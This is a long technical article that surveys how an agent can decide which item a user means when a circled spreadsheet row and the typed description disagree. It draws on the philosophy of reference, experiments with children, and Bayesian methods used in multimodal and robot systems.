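A user's own mark may also be left over from an earlier request. Wang and colleagues' system starts a task only from ink that the user submits. Older ink stays on the canvas, where the user can keep it or submit it again.

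### Real conflicts

Sometimes the user made the mark, it is current, and it indicates a target, but the words still don't fit that target. The user may have made a slip, for example by circling the wrong row or by saying or typing the wrong month. There are two other main explanations.

- A false belief about what an item is. The user thinks row 14 holds the March invoice, so they circle it and call it that. The hand and the words both did what the user intended.
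- An instruction that fits nothing on the screen. The user circles row 14 and asks the agent to delete the May invoice, but no May invoice is visible. It may be on another sheet or hidden by a filter, or it may not exist.

Schmauks separates people who miss a target by accident from people who point at the wrong place because they don't know where the target is. If the user missed by accident, the agent only has to work out which target they meant. But a user who was wrong about where the target is may, once they know the facts, not want the agent to act on either the item they pointed at or the one they named.

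Suppose the user glanced at the table and thought the March hotel bill appeared twice, in rows 13 and 14. They circle the supposed duplicate and type "delete the March hotel invoice". When they learn that row 14 is the April bill, they no longer want to delete anything, because there was no duplicate. An agent that only asks itself whether the circle or the sentence is right will delete a genuine invoice either way. It has to tell the user what row 14 contains. (Philosophers disagree about which item such a user has referred to, and how often each kind of error happens is a separate question.)

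Early systems mostly relied on the words. *Natural Language with Integrated Deictic and Graphic Gestures* (Neal, Thielman and colleagues, 1989) described CUBRICON, a system for planning air force missions. If a user said "this airbase" while pointing at a factory or at nothing, CUBRICON searched outwards from that point, up to a limit, for the closest airbase. If it found one, it carried out the request and told the user about the inconsistency. Otherwise it reported that it had found no airbase nearby.

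This procedure works well when the user's hand slips, and a wrong guess does little harm when the question is about an airbase's status. In the expenses spreadsheet, the same procedure would find the March invoice one row from the circle and delete it. If "March" was the mistake, the user would learn of the inconsistency only after the agent had deleted the wrong invoice.

Kehler and colleagues' rule also starts with the words, discarding every candidate that doesn't fit the description, and then chooses the one the user is gesturing at. They tested it on 174 references made by ten people. In 67 of these, the user gestured at an object while giving the command, and it was always the object they meant. The rule fitted all the data, but the data contained no real conflicts between gesture and words. Kehler and colleagues suspected that their tasks were too simple for the result to hold generally.

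### Checking the circle on row 14

The agent should first check where a mark came from and when it was made, because either can change which item the user is taken to be pointing at. For the user who circled row 14 and typed "delete the March hotel invoice", the checks might go as follows.

1. Did the user draw this mark for this request? The software recorded the user drawing the loop just before typing, so yes. If the loop had been part of the file, the agent would have had only the words to follow.
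2. Has the screen changed since? The screenshot from the moment of drawing shows the April invoice in row 14, where it still is.
3. Does the sentence suggest another role for the mark? "Delete" needs only a target, and the sentence contains no "here", "above this" or "except".
4. Does one item contain the other, or does the mark take in both? The rows are separate, and the loop fits closely around row 14.
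5. Is there a familiar link from the pointed-at item to the named one? Both are hotel invoices, but people don't point at April's bill to identify March's unless they add something like "the one before this".
6. Does anything fit the words? Row 13 does. If nothing did, the agent would check hidden rows and other sheets, then tell the user what it had found.
7. Which errors could explain what remains? The user may have circled the wrong row, typed the wrong month or mistaken the April invoice for the March one. The spreadsheet looks the same in all three cases.

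## Whether pointing or words fix what a person means

Since the 1960s, philosophers of language have argued about what speakers refer to when they point at or describe something other than what they have in mind, and so whether their remarks are true. Psychologists have studied how listeners respond to such speakers, mainly by testing small children. Both lines of work are relevant to the user who circles row 14 and types "March".

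### Pointing at the wrong picture

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals*, words such as "this" and "that" need a gesture or special intention from the speaker to settle what they refer to. Usually the gesture and the intention pick out the same object, but the philosopher David Kaplan invented a case in which they don't.

In an example from Kaplan, he points without turning round at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that the picture shows one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced the picture of Carnap with one of Spiro Agnew, the American politician.

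Kaplan first held that the gesture determines what the speaker refers to, so the remark was a false claim about Agnew's picture. As Reimer explains in *Demonstratives, Demonstrations, and Demonstrata* (1991), Kaplan held this because a competent observer could not naturally interpret the gesture and sentence together in any other way. In a related example, Kaplan points at a man called Paul and says "He now lives in Princeton". If Paul and another man, Charles, had swapped places in disguise, the same words and gesture would have been about Charles.

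The main objection to this view is that a gesture alone never singles out one thing. Anyone who points at a dog also points at its coat, and a casual wave may also take in a pond and a cat. Kaplan accepted this from the start and, within limits, let the speaker's intention determine which thing was meant.

By 1989 Kaplan had come to think that the speaker's intention alone determines the referent, which is the object that the speaker is perceiving, has focused on and intends to point at. He called this the directing intention, because it guides the hand. The gesture was only an "aid to communication, like speaking more slowly and loudly". On this view, a speaker who intends to point at one dog but points at the one beside it has still referred to the first dog, although the listener may not realise it.

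The two views disagree about slips of the hand. If a user looks at row 13, types "delete this" and accidentally circles row 14, "this" refers to row 14 on the earlier view and row 13 on the later one. Both views pick row 14 if the user misreads the table, because that user looks at row 14, means to circle it and does so.

### Grabbing the wrong keys

Reimer objects to the later view with an example in which two sets of keys lie on a shared desk. The speaker spots their own set, reaches for it, grabs the officemate's by mistake and says "These are mine." The officemate can truthfully answer "No, you're wrong." If the speaker's intention fixed the reference, the speaker could hand the keys back and insist on never having claimed them, which would be absurd.

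Reimer concludes that "that dog" refers to whichever dog the speaker has actually indicated, and to nothing if the speaker has indicated no dog. Suppose a user types "delete this March invoice" but draws a loop around only the April one. By Reimer's rule, the phrase refers to nothing, because the user has not indicated a March invoice. If the loop includes both invoices, the word "March" could help pick out the right one, just as Reimer suggests that the noun in "that dog" can combine with a vague gesture towards a dog and several cats to indicate the dog.

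Bach (1992), in *Paving the Road to Reference*, defended the role of intention but argued that only an intention the audience is meant to recognise can fix reference. The speaker at the desk intended to refer to their own keys, but did not expect the officemate to work that out. The speaker expected the officemate to identify the keys as the ones in the speaker's hand, so "these" referred to the officemate's keys. By the same reasoning, Kaplan's remark was about the picture behind him, whatever it showed. Bach and Reimer therefore agree on what was referred to in both cases and disagree only about the explanation.

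Bach's account faces a problem when the speaker gives two ways to identify the object. The user who circles row 14 and types "the March hotel invoice" expects the agent to recognise the target both as the circled row and as the March invoice. Both intentions are meant for the audience, but no row satisfies both. Philosophers call this the problem of conflicting intentions. Bach's examples avoid it because they give the listener only one description of the object, such as "the keys I grabbed".

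Devitt (2021) argues instead that a speaker's perception of an object directly fixes what "this" refers to, and that pointing has a referential role of its own, which helps explain the Carnap case. On this view, the word and the gesture can refer to different things in the same remark. This describes the conflict well, but it doesn't determine which one a listener should act on.

Howard Wettstein held that evidence everyone present can observe, including the rest of the sentence, determines what a speaker refers to. In *Three Views of Demonstrative Reference*, Reimer (1992) gave a counterexample with two dogs, Fido and Spot. A speaker mistakes Spot for Fido, nods vaguely towards both and tells Fido's owner, "That's your dog Fido." On Wettstein's theory, this is a true remark about Fido, because the description fits him. Most people would say the speaker had made a false remark about Spot.

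This is a problem for any agent that only looks for the item matching the words. Someone who misidentifies an item will describe it wrongly, and the description may fit a neighbouring item perfectly. A user who mistakes the April invoice for the March one makes the same error as the speaker who mistook Spot for Fido.

### The man with the martini

In the cases so far, the gesture has mostly determined what the speaker meant. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, considered phrases such as "the man drinking a martini", which seem to identify someone without any pointing. In his example, a party guest sees a man holding a martini glass that, unknown to the guest, contains water, and asks who the man drinking the martini is. Donnellan argued that the question is still about that man, because the description only served to draw attention to him, and he called this a referential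 use.

In an attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. If the head of a teetotallers' society hears that someone is drinking a martini and asks who it is, the question is about whoever is drinking the martini, not a man with a glass of water.

Donnellan extended the distinction to commands. "Bring me the book on the table" may be a request for a particular book, and a helper can satisfy it by fetching that book even if it is beside the table. But if someone has put a book on an antique table that must stay clear, the speaker wants whatever is on the table removed, and fetching a book from beside the table would not satisfy the request.

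The same words, "Delete the March hotel invoice", can be used referentially or attributively. A user who has row 14 in mind but has misread its date is using the phrase referentially, so Donnellan's account favours row 14. A user whose March trip fell through is using it attributively and wants the March entry deleted wherever it is listed, which is in row 13.

The best-known objection is in Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). In his version of the party, a speaker glances at a teetotaller and says that the man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight. Kripke distinguished the semantic referent, which is what the words stand for in the language on that occasion, from the speaker's referent, which is roughly what the speaker has in mind and believes the words describe. The teetotaller can be the speaker's referent even though the phrase "the man drinking champagne"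 does not stand for him.

This mirrors a more familiar distinction between what words mean and what a person means by them. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* give the example of someone saying that the police are around the corner. The words give only the location of the police, but the speaker may mean that it is time to run.

For the user who misread the date, Kripke's semantic referent is row 13 and the speaker's referent is row 14. A later objection is that the party examples work because the guests can see whom the speaker is looking at. The examples may therefore show a difference between the words and the public evidence, without involving the speaker's private thoughts. An agent has even less evidence than the guests, because it can't see where the user is looking. It can learn from Kripke's distinction that the two referents can differ, but not how to detect when they do.

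### What a helper should do

These theories all concern what someone has said, but a helper has to decide what to do, and the right action can differ from the literal content of the request.

Suppose the speaker at the shared desk had picked up the wrong keys and asked the officemate, "Could you put these in my coat?" Reimer and Bach would agree that "these" were the officemate's keys. A sensible officemate would still put the speaker's own keys in the coat, or at least mention the mix-up. If Kaplan had asked an assistant to take "that" down and send it to an exhibition on Carnap, the assistant should not have sent a picture of Agnew. In both cases the helper can tell from the purpose of the request that the speaker has made a mistake, without needing a theory of reference.

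Even a correct theory of reference would not always identify the right action. In the earlier example, the user believes that row 14 is a duplicate of the March invoice. Under Kripke's distinction, row 14 is the speaker's referent and row 13 is the semantic referent, but the user, once told the facts, wants to keep both. Reference concerns the item a person is talking about, while the intended target also depends on what the person is trying to achieve.

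The thought experiments also differ from the agent's problem in what is known at the start. Kaplan tells the reader that someone has switched the pictures, and Reimer tells the reader which keys the speaker meant to grab. The debate is about what follows from these known facts. An agent starts with the gesture and the sentence and has to infer what mistake was probably made.

Wettstein's emphasis on public evidence is more useful for deciding who is at fault after an error. He held that speakers are responsible for the cues that a competent, attentive listener would take them to be using. If a user circles row 14, types "delete this" and loses the wrong invoice, the agent can fairly say that it followed clear instructions. If the user also typed "March" and row 14 is from another month, the agent has no such excuse, because an attentive listener would have noticed the mismatch.

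### Children who hear one name and see another object

Grassmann and Tomasello (2010), in *Young children follow pointing over words in interpreting acts of reference*, tested children aged two and four in a situation almost exactly like the agent's. An adult set out two objects, pointed at one and asked for the other.

| Study | Adult pointed at | Adult asked for | Children's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
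| 1 | A familiar object, such as a cup | "The modi", an invented word | Almost always the object pointed at |
| 2 | An unfamiliar object | "The car", with a car present | Mostly the object pointed at |
| 3 | A familiar object, such as a cup | "The car", with a car present | No overall preference |

The averages in the third study don't show how the age groups differed. According to a blog post, *Summary Grassman and Tomasello 2010* (2010), the two-year-olds switched between following the pointing and following the word from trial to trial. Half of the four-year-olds always followed the pointing, and the other half always followed the word.

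The proposed explanation is that children try to fit both cues into one sensible message. In the first study, they could treat "modi" as another name for a cup. In the second, they could suppose that "car" also covers the strange object. In the third, they had no easy reinterpretation, because they already knew that a cup isn't a car and could see a real car beside it. The expenses spreadsheet is most like the third study, because "March" and "April" are both familiar words, each has an obvious match on the screen, and "March" can't reasonably be taken to mean April.

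How the adult pointed also mattered. In 2006, Jaswal and Hansen reported nearly the opposite result with 24 children aged three and four. When the experimenter pointed at a familiar object and asked for something with an invented name, almost all the children chose the unfamiliar object because they assumed that a thing has only one name (mutual exclusivity). They had still noticed the cue. In a variant where the experimenter looked at the familiar object, some children checked under the table on that side before choosing the other object.

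Grassmann and Tomasello suspected that the child didn't see the gestures in that experiment as messages, because the experimenter had made small pointing movements without looking where they pointed. When Grassmann and Tomasello used a similarly unengaged gesture, it had no clear advantage over the word. Children favoured the gesture over the word when the adult stretched out a whole arm and looked back and forth between the object and the child. Psychologists call such behaviour ostensive, meaning that it openly signals an intention to communicate.

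Verhagen, Grassmann and Küntay later tested whether bilingual and monolingual children weigh pointing and words differently. Their study, *Monolingual and bilingual children's resolution of referential conflicts* (2017), compared 35 monolingual and 32 bilingual children aged between two and four. The bilingual children followed pointing more often than the monolingual children, and did so more in their weaker language than in their stronger one.

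*Children's reliance on pointing and mutual exclusivity in word-referent mapping* (Falkeisen and Verhagen, 2024) combined the Dutch results from that experiment with a second set, for a total of 157 children. The experimenter placed the objects a shoulder's width apart, pointed for five seconds with an outstretched arm, and gave no feedback on the child's choice. Children followed the pointing in 82% of trials with an invented word and 67% with a familiar one. These trials always included one unfamiliar object, so they match Grassmann and Tomasello's first two studies, not the third.

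In this larger sample, the multilingual children were about as likely to follow pointing as the others (75% against 74%), but among the multilingual children, those with smaller Dutch vocabularies followed it more. This suggests that the difference found in 2017 had more to do with how well a child knew the words than with bilingualism. An agent could reasonably give words less weight, similarly, when its speech recogniser is unsure of them.

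Children don't always settle on one answer immediately. Ates and Küntay (2025), in *When Words and Pointing Compete*, recorded which object two- to four-year-olds touched first and which they finally handed over. The children changed their choice in 17% to 34% of trials, depending on the condition, and commented on the contradiction in 13% to 40%. Pointing was the stronger cue overall, even though one condition used two familiar objects, as Grassmann and Tomasello's third study had. The tie between pointing and words in that study may therefore depend on details of the procedure.

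These experiments can't show that the children who followed the pointing were right, because the adults staged the conflict and did not want one object more than the other. The results describe how young listeners interpret a contradictory request, but not how often speakers point at the wrong thing or say the wrong word.

### How often adults' gestures mislead

Ordinary conversation gives a better idea of how reliable speakers are. In *The Reliability of Non-verbal Cues for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gross, Krenn and Scheutz (2017) filmed 16 adults as each explained to another person how to join two parts of a tube and mount it in a box. The instructors referred to objects 207 times. Annotators judged which object each instructor meant and checked whether the words, gestures and gaze agreed with that judgement.

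| Cue | References where it was available | How often it indicated the right object |
|---|---|---|
| Words that identified one object | 48 | 100% |
| Gestures | 37 | 76% |
| Gaze | 207 | 40% |

Clear words were never wrong in this sample, but about one gesture in four was misleading. Many of the misleading gestures had ordinary causes, such as an instructor holding a gesture while going on to mention other objects, or gesturing with both hands in different directions. Gross and colleagues could correct for some of this by checking the verb and following the moving hand. Gaze was too erratic to use, and they found no pattern in when it was reliable.

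The perfect score for words may overstate how reliable they are. Even if the references were independent, 48 successes out of 48 are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The annotators also had to infer the intended object from the same recordings. If an instructor had said "red" while thinking of the green marker, the annotators could easily have recorded the red marker as the intended one and counted the slip as a correct reference.

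The instructors' words also failed to identify the object on their own in 159 of the 207 references, as with "the thing" or "here". Listeners had to use what the instructor was holding, where an object was moving and what the verb required. Gestures can be less reliable than a full description but still necessary when the speaker doesn't give one.

This study observed natural references and did not test clear words against clear pointing. Gross and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati on conflicts between speech and gaze, in which participants selected objects on a robot's instructions. They responded faster when the robot looked at the object it named, but a misleading look did not slow them down compared with no look. This is consistent with the low reliability of gaze in the tube task, but it is weak evidence about a deliberate gesture like a circle.

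### From a pointing finger to a cursor or circle

Ostensive behaviour, which shows that someone intends to communicate, probably matters on screens too. Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller (2025), in *What or where?*, found signs that it matters to 14-month-old infants. An experimenter pointed at one of two toys, swapped their positions while the infant watched, and let the infant choose. When she had greeted the infant by name and made eye contact, infants tended to choose the toy now in the place she had pointed at. When she wore dark glasses and did not address them, they chose at random. A circle drawn while giving an instruction is much closer to pointing with a greeting and eye contact, while a resting cursor resembles pointing without them.

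The swap also shows that a gesture can indicate either a place or a thing. Of the 18 infants who showed a preference, 15 took it to indicate a place, but we can't infer from this what an adult wants from software. Someone who circles an invoice and then sorts the table almost certainly still means the invoice.

Brinck (2006) argues in *The origin and essence of linguistic reference* that a word's meaning belongs to the language and stays constant across situations, whereas pointing depends on the shared situation in which it happens. Scrolling can therefore mislead an agent about what a user's circle refers to, but it doesn't change what the word "March" means.

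The accuracy of pointing in these studies is harder to carry over to screens. The children's objects stood far enough apart that nobody could have thought the gesture was meant for a neighboring one. On a spreadsheet, a slip usually lands on the next row, which is also a plausible target. The experiments therefore don't support trusting a screen gesture as much as the children trusted an outstretched arm. The 76% figure for gestures should not be used as an estimate for circles either, because circles are easier to read than a pointing hand and the figure came from people whose hands were often busy with a tube.

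The consequences of a wrong choice also differ. A child who picked the wrong toy just played with it for a minute. When two adults work together, the speaker can usually see the listener reach for the wrong object and stop them. A user who has delegated a deletion can't stop a mistake this way unless the agent gives them the chance.

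## Estimating the intended target from both cues

The agent can estimate the probability that the user's hand slipped and the probability that the user typed the wrong word, but no theory of reference can determine which happened. For each candidate, the agent estimates how probable the circle and the sentence together would be if the user wanted that item, and it favours the candidates for which this probability is highest.

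### The formula

For each candidate r, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | mark, words) ∝ P(r) × P(mark | r) × P(words | r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies the three numbers for each candidate, adds up the products, and divides each product by that total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

- P(r) is the prior, the probability that the user would want this item acted on, judged before the agent looks at the mark or the words. It can come from the task history. If the user has spent ten minutes cancelling a trip in March, the March invoice starts ahead.
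- P(mark | r) is the probability that a user who wanted r would have made this mark. The pointing-error model described earlier supplies it, with some allowance for people who aim accurately at the wrong thing.
- P(words | r) is the probability that a user who wanted r would have used these words. A language model can supply it, because such models assign a probability to each possible next word. A developer can give the model the table, state that the user wants row 14 deleted, and read off the probability of "March" in the request.

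Many systems instead use a model to estimate how likely each candidate is, given the sentence. This estimate, P(r | words), already combines the prior with the evidence from the words, so an agent that multiplies it by the prior again counts the task history twice.

Multiplying the last two factors is valid only if, given the row the user wants, a pointing error makes a typing error no more or less likely. That is plausible for simple slips, since a shaky hand doesn't change which month the user has in mind.

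### Row 13 or row 14

In the expenses spreadsheet, the user circled row 14 (April) and typed "delete the March hotel invoice". The figures below are illustrative and apply only if the user meant either row 14 or the March invoice's row. Of the typed words, only "March" helps tell the two rows apart, since the rest fit both.

| | Row 13 (March) | Row 14 (April) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
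| Probability of circling row 14 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Probability of typing "March" | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Product of the three | 0.0190 | 0.0135 |
| Probability after dividing by the total | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Together, the two cues favour the named row, row 13, by only 1.4 to one. The circle favours row 14 by 22.5 to one (0.90 / 0.04), and the word "March" favours row 13 by about 32 to one (0.95 / 0.03). Each cue is strong evidence, but they nearly cancel.

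With a lead that small, the prior can determine which target is most likely. If the task history made the April invoice twice as likely a target as the March one, row 14 would lead with a probability of 0.587. *Embodied Multimodal Agents to Bridge the Understanding Gap* (Krishnaswamy and Alalyani, 2021) includes a sample dialogue in which history matters in this way. The user tells Diana, an animated assistant, to put a block on "the green block you just moved" while pointing at a red block that Diana has just put down. The colour favours a green block, but the pointing and the recent action both favour the red one, and Diana checks whether that is the one the user means.

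### How distance and detail change the answer

Now suppose the April invoice is in row 23, ten rows below the March one, and the user circles it neatly. A user aiming at row 13 would hardly ever hit row 23 by accident, so the probability of this circle if the user meant the March invoice falls from 0.04 to perhaps 0.001. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the user may have misread the table. With the other figures unchanged, the probability that the user meant the circled row is now about 0.97.

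A more detailed description has the opposite effect. Suppose the April invoice is back in row 14 and the user types "delete the March invoice from the Harbour Hotel, three nights, $412". Every detail fits row 13 and none fits row 14. A user who wanted row 14 would have to get the month, hotel, length of stay and price all wrong. If the probability of that is 0.0005 instead of 0.03, the probability that the user wants row 13 rises to about 0.988.

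| Illustrative case | Named item | Pointed-at item |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent rows, only the month differs | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Rows ten apart, only the month differs | 0.034 | 0.966 |
| Adjacent rows, detailed description | 0.988 | 0.012 |

On these figures, an agent that always followed the words would delete the wrong invoice about 97% of the time in the second case. An agent that always followed the pointing would do so about 99% of the time in the third. In the first case, either policy would be wrong at least four times in ten. Neither cue deserves fixed priority, because the strength of each depends on how easily a mistake could have produced it. (Whether a probability of 0.585 is enough to act on is a separate decision, which depends on the cost of a mistake.)

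### Mutual disambiguation

Researchers began measuring the benefit of combining speech and pointing in the 1990s, when speech recognition was poor. In *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture*, Oviatt (1999) analysed more than 2,000 commands that people gave by voice and pen. Oviatt's later account, *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, describes the system, QuickSet, which ran on a handheld computer and let people manage simulated floods and fires on a map.

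QuickSet kept one ranked list of guesses about what the user had said and another about what the user had drawn, and looked for pairs that formed a legal command. In one logged example, a user said "zoom out" and drew a checkmark. The speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" fourth, but its top three guesses could combine only with a circle or a question mark, and the gesture recogniser had proposed neither. QuickSet discarded those three and zoomed out. Oviatt called this mutual disambiguation because either input can correct a misreading of the other.

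Mutual disambiguation rescued one command in eight, and total speech errors fell by 41% compared with speech recognition alone. Speech recognition was less accurate for the eight participants with foreign accents than for the eight native speakers, but mutual disambiguation rescued 15% of the accented speakers' commands, against 8.5% for native speakers. With both inputs combined, the two groups' recognition rates no longer differed significantly. In a second study of 22 people, mutual disambiguation rescued 9.5% of commands given in a quiet room and 16% of those given while walking through a cafeteria.

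These figures concern the computer's errors, so the one-in-eight figure doesn't estimate how often an agent could recover from a user's own slip. The user who wanted to zoom out spoke and drew correctly, but the software misrecognised the speech. When a user types "March" but means April, the software reads the word correctly, and no rule about legal commands excludes either row. Spoken requests can contain both kinds of error, so the probability of receiving "March" from someone who wants row 14 should include the chance of a recognition error.

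QuickSet's design also depended on keeping the lower-ranked guesses. If the speech recogniser had passed on only its top guess, the system could not have used the checkmark to recover a lower-ranked one.

### Scoring houses on a map

*A probabilistic approach to reference resolution in multimodal user interfaces* (Chai, Hong and Zhou, 2004) introduced a method that keeps a probability for each object the user might mean. Users of the system asked about houses for sale on a map by speaking and by pointing or circling. House icons were drawn on top of town icons, so one gesture could match several objects.

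The system gave each object near a gesture a selection probability based on its distance from the gesture's focus. It also scored how well the object fitted the user's phrase and how close in time the gesture was to the phrase. An early version, in *Combining Semantic and Temporal Constraints for Multimodal Integration in Conversation Systems*, scored timing as exp(−t / 2000), where t is the gap in milliseconds. A gesture one second away from the phrase scored 0.61, and one four seconds away scored 0.14. Objects from the earlier conversation received a fixed score of 0.1. The system then searched for the best overall match between phrases and objects, and left a phrase unresolved if its match scored below a threshold.

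*Performance Evaluation and Error Analysis for Multimodal Reference Resolution*, by Chai, Prasov and Hong, reports a test of the system with eleven people. The system identified everything the user referred to in 137 of 219 requests. It succeeded in 111 of the 129 requests in which the recogniser transcribed the referring words correctly, and in 26 of the other 90. Speech recognition caused 55% of the failures, a share that would presumably be much smaller with current recognisers.

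In the later *Cognitive Principles in Robust Multimodal Interpretation*, Chai, Prasov and Qu (2006) tested a simpler scoring method against a fixed-priority list of rules that begins "if an object is gestured to, choose that object". On the same requests, with some misrecognised words corrected by hand, the rules resolved 100 and the scoring method 148. This is only indirect support for weighing the cues, because the rules failed mainly on requests with several gestures or phrases and on gestures that fitted more than one object. The scoring method also gave gestures some priority, since it considered gestured-at objects before any others.

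Its scoring also contained a stricter priority. If an object's known features contradicted the user's description, its compatibility score was zero, and multiplying by zero eliminated the object. In the spreadsheet, "March" would eliminate row 14 however carefully the user had circled it. Even an agent that combines probabilities can let one cue rule out an object regardless of the other, so no factor should be exactly zero unless the mistake it describes is impossible.

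Chai, Prasov and Hong give an example of how letting one cue veto a target can fail. A user says "show me the red house" while pointing at a house, then says "the green house" while still pointing at the same one. They interpret this as the user correcting a slip of the tongue. An agent that ruled out that house on hearing "red" would have excluded the one the user meant.

### Filling in pronouns with language models

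Newer systems use a language model to do much of the work of combining the cues. GazePointAR, a 2024 voice assistant for augmented-reality glasses, uses eye gaze, pointing and the conversation so far to work out what the wearer means by words such as "this". The first version replaced the pronoun with a description of whatever the wearer was looking or pointing at, then sent the rewritten question to the model. If someone looked at a juice bottle and asked "How much is this?", the system replaced "this" with a description of the bottle that included the text on its label.

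In a laboratory study, 12 people made up 32 questions, and GazePointAR answered 13 satisfactorily. A second version, which gave the model the original question together with the gaze and pointing data, answered 20 of 48 during five days of everyday use by the lead researcher. These rates are a weak measure of how well the assistant combined the cues, because many failures had other causes, such as a missing price or an object that the vision software couldn't recognise.

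The change between GazePointAR's versions matters more when pointing and words conflict. Replacing the pronoun commits the system to one object before the model receives the question, while passing on the original question with the evidence lets the model detect a mismatch between them. But GazePointAR used pointing to fill gaps in what people said, and its tests didn't include people who named one thing while pointing at another.

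Bovo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context*, took transcripts of six pairs of people discussing a virtual apartment and added notes on what the speakers were looking at and pointing to. With these notes, a GPT model's accuracy in identifying what the speakers meant was 26.5% higher than with the transcripts alone. The system prioritized pointing over gaze when both were available, but only to fill in vague phrases, so this gives no reason to prioritize pointing over a phrase that names something.

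Pointing helps most when the words leave the target uncertain. According to *Gesture Enhanced Comprehension of Ambiguous Human-to-Robot Instructions* (2020), imprecise pointing improved a robot's accuracy by about 30% on ambiguous instructions. In *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue*, gesture also helped models trained on the task in the passages where they were least certain from speech alone. This pattern follows from the formula. A gesture that favours one candidate by 20 to one can't change the choice if the words favour another by 1,000 to one, but it determines the choice if the words fit both equally.

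### Robots that update a belief

Two robot systems from 2026 come close to implementing the formula. In *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026), a vision-language model lists the objects and places that might fit an instruction and gives each a confidence score. A separate geometric model computes, for every point in the scene, how probable the observed pointing direction would be if that point were the target. The system multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to 1. On 100 real scenes, it outperformed every other method tested, including several that used only a vision-language model. Lu and colleagues observe that such models can be overconfident and reason poorly about space when they have to combine pointing and language on their own.

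*LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot searching for an object. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each place the object might be. After each observation, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of what it saw, what it heard and what the person pointed at, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Its language score has a floor above zero, so a poor match with the words never eliminates a candidate.

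The system also raises each likelihood to a power, which acts as a weight. At 1 the cue counts in full, and at 0 the robot ignores it. If the agent in the spreadsheet gave the circle a weight of one half, the circle's likelihood ratio would fall from 22.5 to one to 4.7 to one, and the probability of row 13 would rise from 0.585 to 0.87. Because the weights can change the result this much, a developer should base them on each cue's measured reliability.

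He and colleagues ran simulated searches in which the instructions were sometimes wrong.

| Instruction given to the robot | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Correct speech and gesture | 88.8% |
| Correct speech only | 71.0% |
| Correct gesture only | 61.8% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Wrong gesture | 17.0% |
| Wrong speech | 9.3% |
| Conflicting speech and gesture | 2.4% |

Two correct cues worked better than one, but a wrong cue was much worse than no instruction. The robot gave its instructions so much weight that its own observations seldom corrected them. The 2.4% success rate for conflicting cues is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify what the conflict was. If neither cue indicated the target, no way of combining them could have found it. If one cue did, the belief update handled the conflict very badly.

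In a separate test, He and colleagues kept the robot in one place in a ten-by-ten grid world with five objects, three of them identical red cups, and measured how quickly its belief narrowed. Over ten looks, uncertainty fell by 60.8% with speech and gesture, 40.6% with gesture alone and 34.2% with speech alone. A narrower belief isn't necessarily more accurate, and an agent that updates repeatedly should count each cue only once. If the agent in the spreadsheet applied the same circle twice, as though the user had drawn two, its belief in row 14 would rise from 0.415 to 0.94 with no new evidence.

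### One mistake behind both cues

Both robot systems assume that errors in speech and gesture are independent, which He and colleagues list as a limitation. The assumption fails when one false belief affects both what the user points at and what they say.

A user who mistakenly thinks row 14 holds the March invoice will circle row 14 and type "March" without slipping. Suppose, again for illustration, that one request in fifty comes from such a user, that the other requests are split equally between the two rows, and that 0.04 and 0.03 cover only slips in pointing and typing. The mistaken user would produce both cues with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Given the circle and the sentence, the three explanations compare as follows.

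- The user wanted row 13 and circled the wrong row: 38%.
- The user wanted row 14 and typed the wrong month: 27%.
- The user took the April invoice for the March one: 35%.

The probability that the user holds the false belief rises from 2% to 35% because this belief explains both cues with a single mistake. The target is still uncertain, since a user with this belief may want row 13, row 14 or neither deleted. An agent that compares only "row 13" with "row 14" leaves out this third explanation and will divide its probability between the other two.

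A single mistake can also make both cues point to the wrong row. Suppose the user wants to remove the bill for a cancelled trip and thinks the trip was in March when it was in April. They circle row 13 and type "March". If errors were independent, the chance that they wanted row 14, the April invoice, would be about 0.14%. If one in fifty users who want the April invoice has the wrong month in mind, the chance rises to about 2%. A detailed description can have the same problem, since a user who copies the hotel, dates and price from the wrong row gets them all wrong through one mistake.

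The two cues can be dependent even when the user has no false belief, because people adjust their gestures to their words. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) reviews research on speech and gesture and concludes that a gesture has to be interpreted in relation to the speech that accompanies it. A user who has typed a full description may circle carelessly, relying on the words to identify the target. If that raised the chance of circling row 14 by mistake from 0.04 to 0.08, the probability that the user meant row 13 would rise to about 0.74. The remedy is to replace P(mark | r) with P(mark | r, words), the probability of the mark given both the target and the user's words. To estimate it, a developer needs recordings of people who point at an item and also name it in full, but the same review notes that people more often use gesture and speech to supply different information.

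### Probabilities that can't be trusted

When the two cues nearly cancel, small errors in the estimated probabilities can change which target is most likely. If the true probability of typing "March" for the April invoice were 0.06 instead of 0.03, row 14 would be the most likely target, with a probability of 0.587. A developer who watched 100 people ask for the April invoice would expect three such slips at the lower rate and six at the higher, a difference that chance could easily hide.

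A language model's confidence scores are not necessarily better. A model is well calibrated if the things it rates as 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose not to calibrate their model's scores because that would have required a very large dataset. The scores can still rank candidates usefully, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the robot will be right nine times in ten.

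*SafeGround* (2026) offers a partial remedy for models that locate items on a screen. It samples several answers to the same request and measures how much they disagree. It then uses requests with known targets to try to find a level of disagreement below which errors stay within a limit the developer has chosen, and reports if no level meets that limit. An agent could calibrate its combined probabilities in a similar way, but the test requests would have to include real conflicts, because a threshold set on requests where pointing and words agree could be badly wrong when they don't.

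### When the target isn't on the list

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1 even when the intended item isn't among the candidates. If a filter hides row 13 and the agent lists only visible rows, row 14 may receive nearly all the probability even though "March" doesn't describe it, making the agent look certain about the wrong row.

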